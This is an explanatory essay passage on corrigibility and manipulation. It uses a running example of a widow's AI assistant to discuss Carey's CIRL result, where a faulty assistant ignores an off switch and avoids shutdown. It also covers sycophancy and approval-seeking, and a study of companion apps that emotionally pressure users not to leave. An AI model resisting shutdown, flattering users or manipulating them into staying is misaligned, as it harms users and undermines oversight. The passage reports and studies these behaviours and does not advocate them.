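The machine may also be confident because of a mistake in its own program. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an abstract example that we can turn into a choice between medicines. The widow's old tablets are worth 1 point to her. New ones are worth 2 if she isn't allergic to them and −50 if she is, and there is an even chance that she is. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus:

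true value of the new tablets = 2 − 52 × allergy

value in the faulty program = 2 + 52 × allergy

Here "allergy" is 1 if she has one and 0 if she doesn't. The faulty assistant values the new tablets at 2 if she isn't allergic and 54 if she is, so it orders them either way. Telling it about her allergy only raises the value it assigns them. She is allergic and the assistant is faulty in 5% of cases, which lowers her average score by 2.5 points, more than she could gain in all the other cases.

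An off switch doesn't help if the assistant can ignore it. The faulty program assigns a value of 0 to being switched off and a value of 2 or 54 to carrying on, depending on whether she is allergic. The assistant is uncertain about the allergy, but carrying on scores higher either way, so it carries on. The mistake is in the formula, which the assistant treats as certain.

Carey found that a switch the machine must obey works much better. The widow can tell the assistant to keep the old tablets, then switch it off if it disobeys. A working assistant earns her 1 point and a faulty one earns her nothing, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the switch would work if it can. And if the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, even a working one shuts down and does nothing for her.

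Developers would probably notice a reversed sign in testing. But Carey argues that other errors, such as wrong starting beliefs, can cause the same problem, and some would be much harder to find. For example, an assistant whose program leaves out companionship couldn't learn from the widow's objections that she misses people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why a machine with a suitable goal and accurate beliefs should accept correction, but people most need a shutdown button when the goal is unsuitable or the beliefs are wrong.

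### What training gives a language model

The off-switch result requires a system that aims to maximise a person's reward and knows that it is uncertain what that reward is. A language model may not have this goal, because developers train it by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly, not by writing the goal into it. This training could produce a model that tries to help people, or one that has only learned what a helpful reply looks like. The two might behave the same way for a long time.

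A model that pursued a user's welfare would behave differently from one that pursued her approval when the most helpful advice was unwelcome. Suppose the widow would be best off spending her evenings with a neighbour and using the assistant less. The first model would encourage this even if she rated the advice poorly, while the second might tell her that she deserved a quiet evening in. Research on sycophancy shows that current models sometimes give answers that win approval over answers that help more, though it doesn't prove that approval is their goal in general.

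The same uncertainty applies to obedience. A model that stops when people tell it to may have learned to treat their instructions as evidence about what is good for them, as the machine in the off-switch game does. Or it may have learned only that stopping earns approval, in which case we can't use the theorem to predict what the model would do in a situation unlike its training.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

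Companion apps offer users an AI friend, partner or confidant. Many make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

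The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion, and then sent a message such as "It's time for me to head out." They repeated this 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some companions said that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed that they would suffer or described physically holding the user back. Because the users were simulated, the rates in real conversations could differ.

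The researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether such replies work. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The second experiment used a neutral goodbye in place of the kind one in the first.

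| Companion's reply | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begging the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

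Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the ordinary goodbye did. Hinting that there was more to say worked best and did not make people significantly more likely to want to stop using the app, so a company would have little commercial reason to remove the hint. In another experiment, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to write back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who wrote "You take care of yourself too" to a companion that said it feared being left alone.

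The delays were short, usually no more than a minute or two. The experiments didn't test whether they did lasting harm, and don't prove that the companies designed the replies to delay users. A model could have learned to write clingy replies from romantic fiction. But if a company judges its app by how long people use it, it has a reason to keep such replies wherever they came from. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, evaluated the five most popular companion apps and found substantial manipulative design in all of them, meant to keep users engaged and spending money. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) also reports that companion apps are developing ways to make money from people's wish for a relationship, including limits on how much users can chat.

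These tactics don't always require much understanding of the user. A companion that promises one more thing only has to recognise a goodbye. Begging instead exploits the user's empathy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that a companion which appears distressed can activate people's urge to care, and predicts that this will keep users longer the more attached they are to it. If that is right, the widow could find it harder to say goodnight to her assistant the more she relied on it.

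The sixth app that De Freitas and colleagues tested, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and sold no premium extras at the time. This result shows that an AI companion can let people leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to tell which of its differences from the others mattered.
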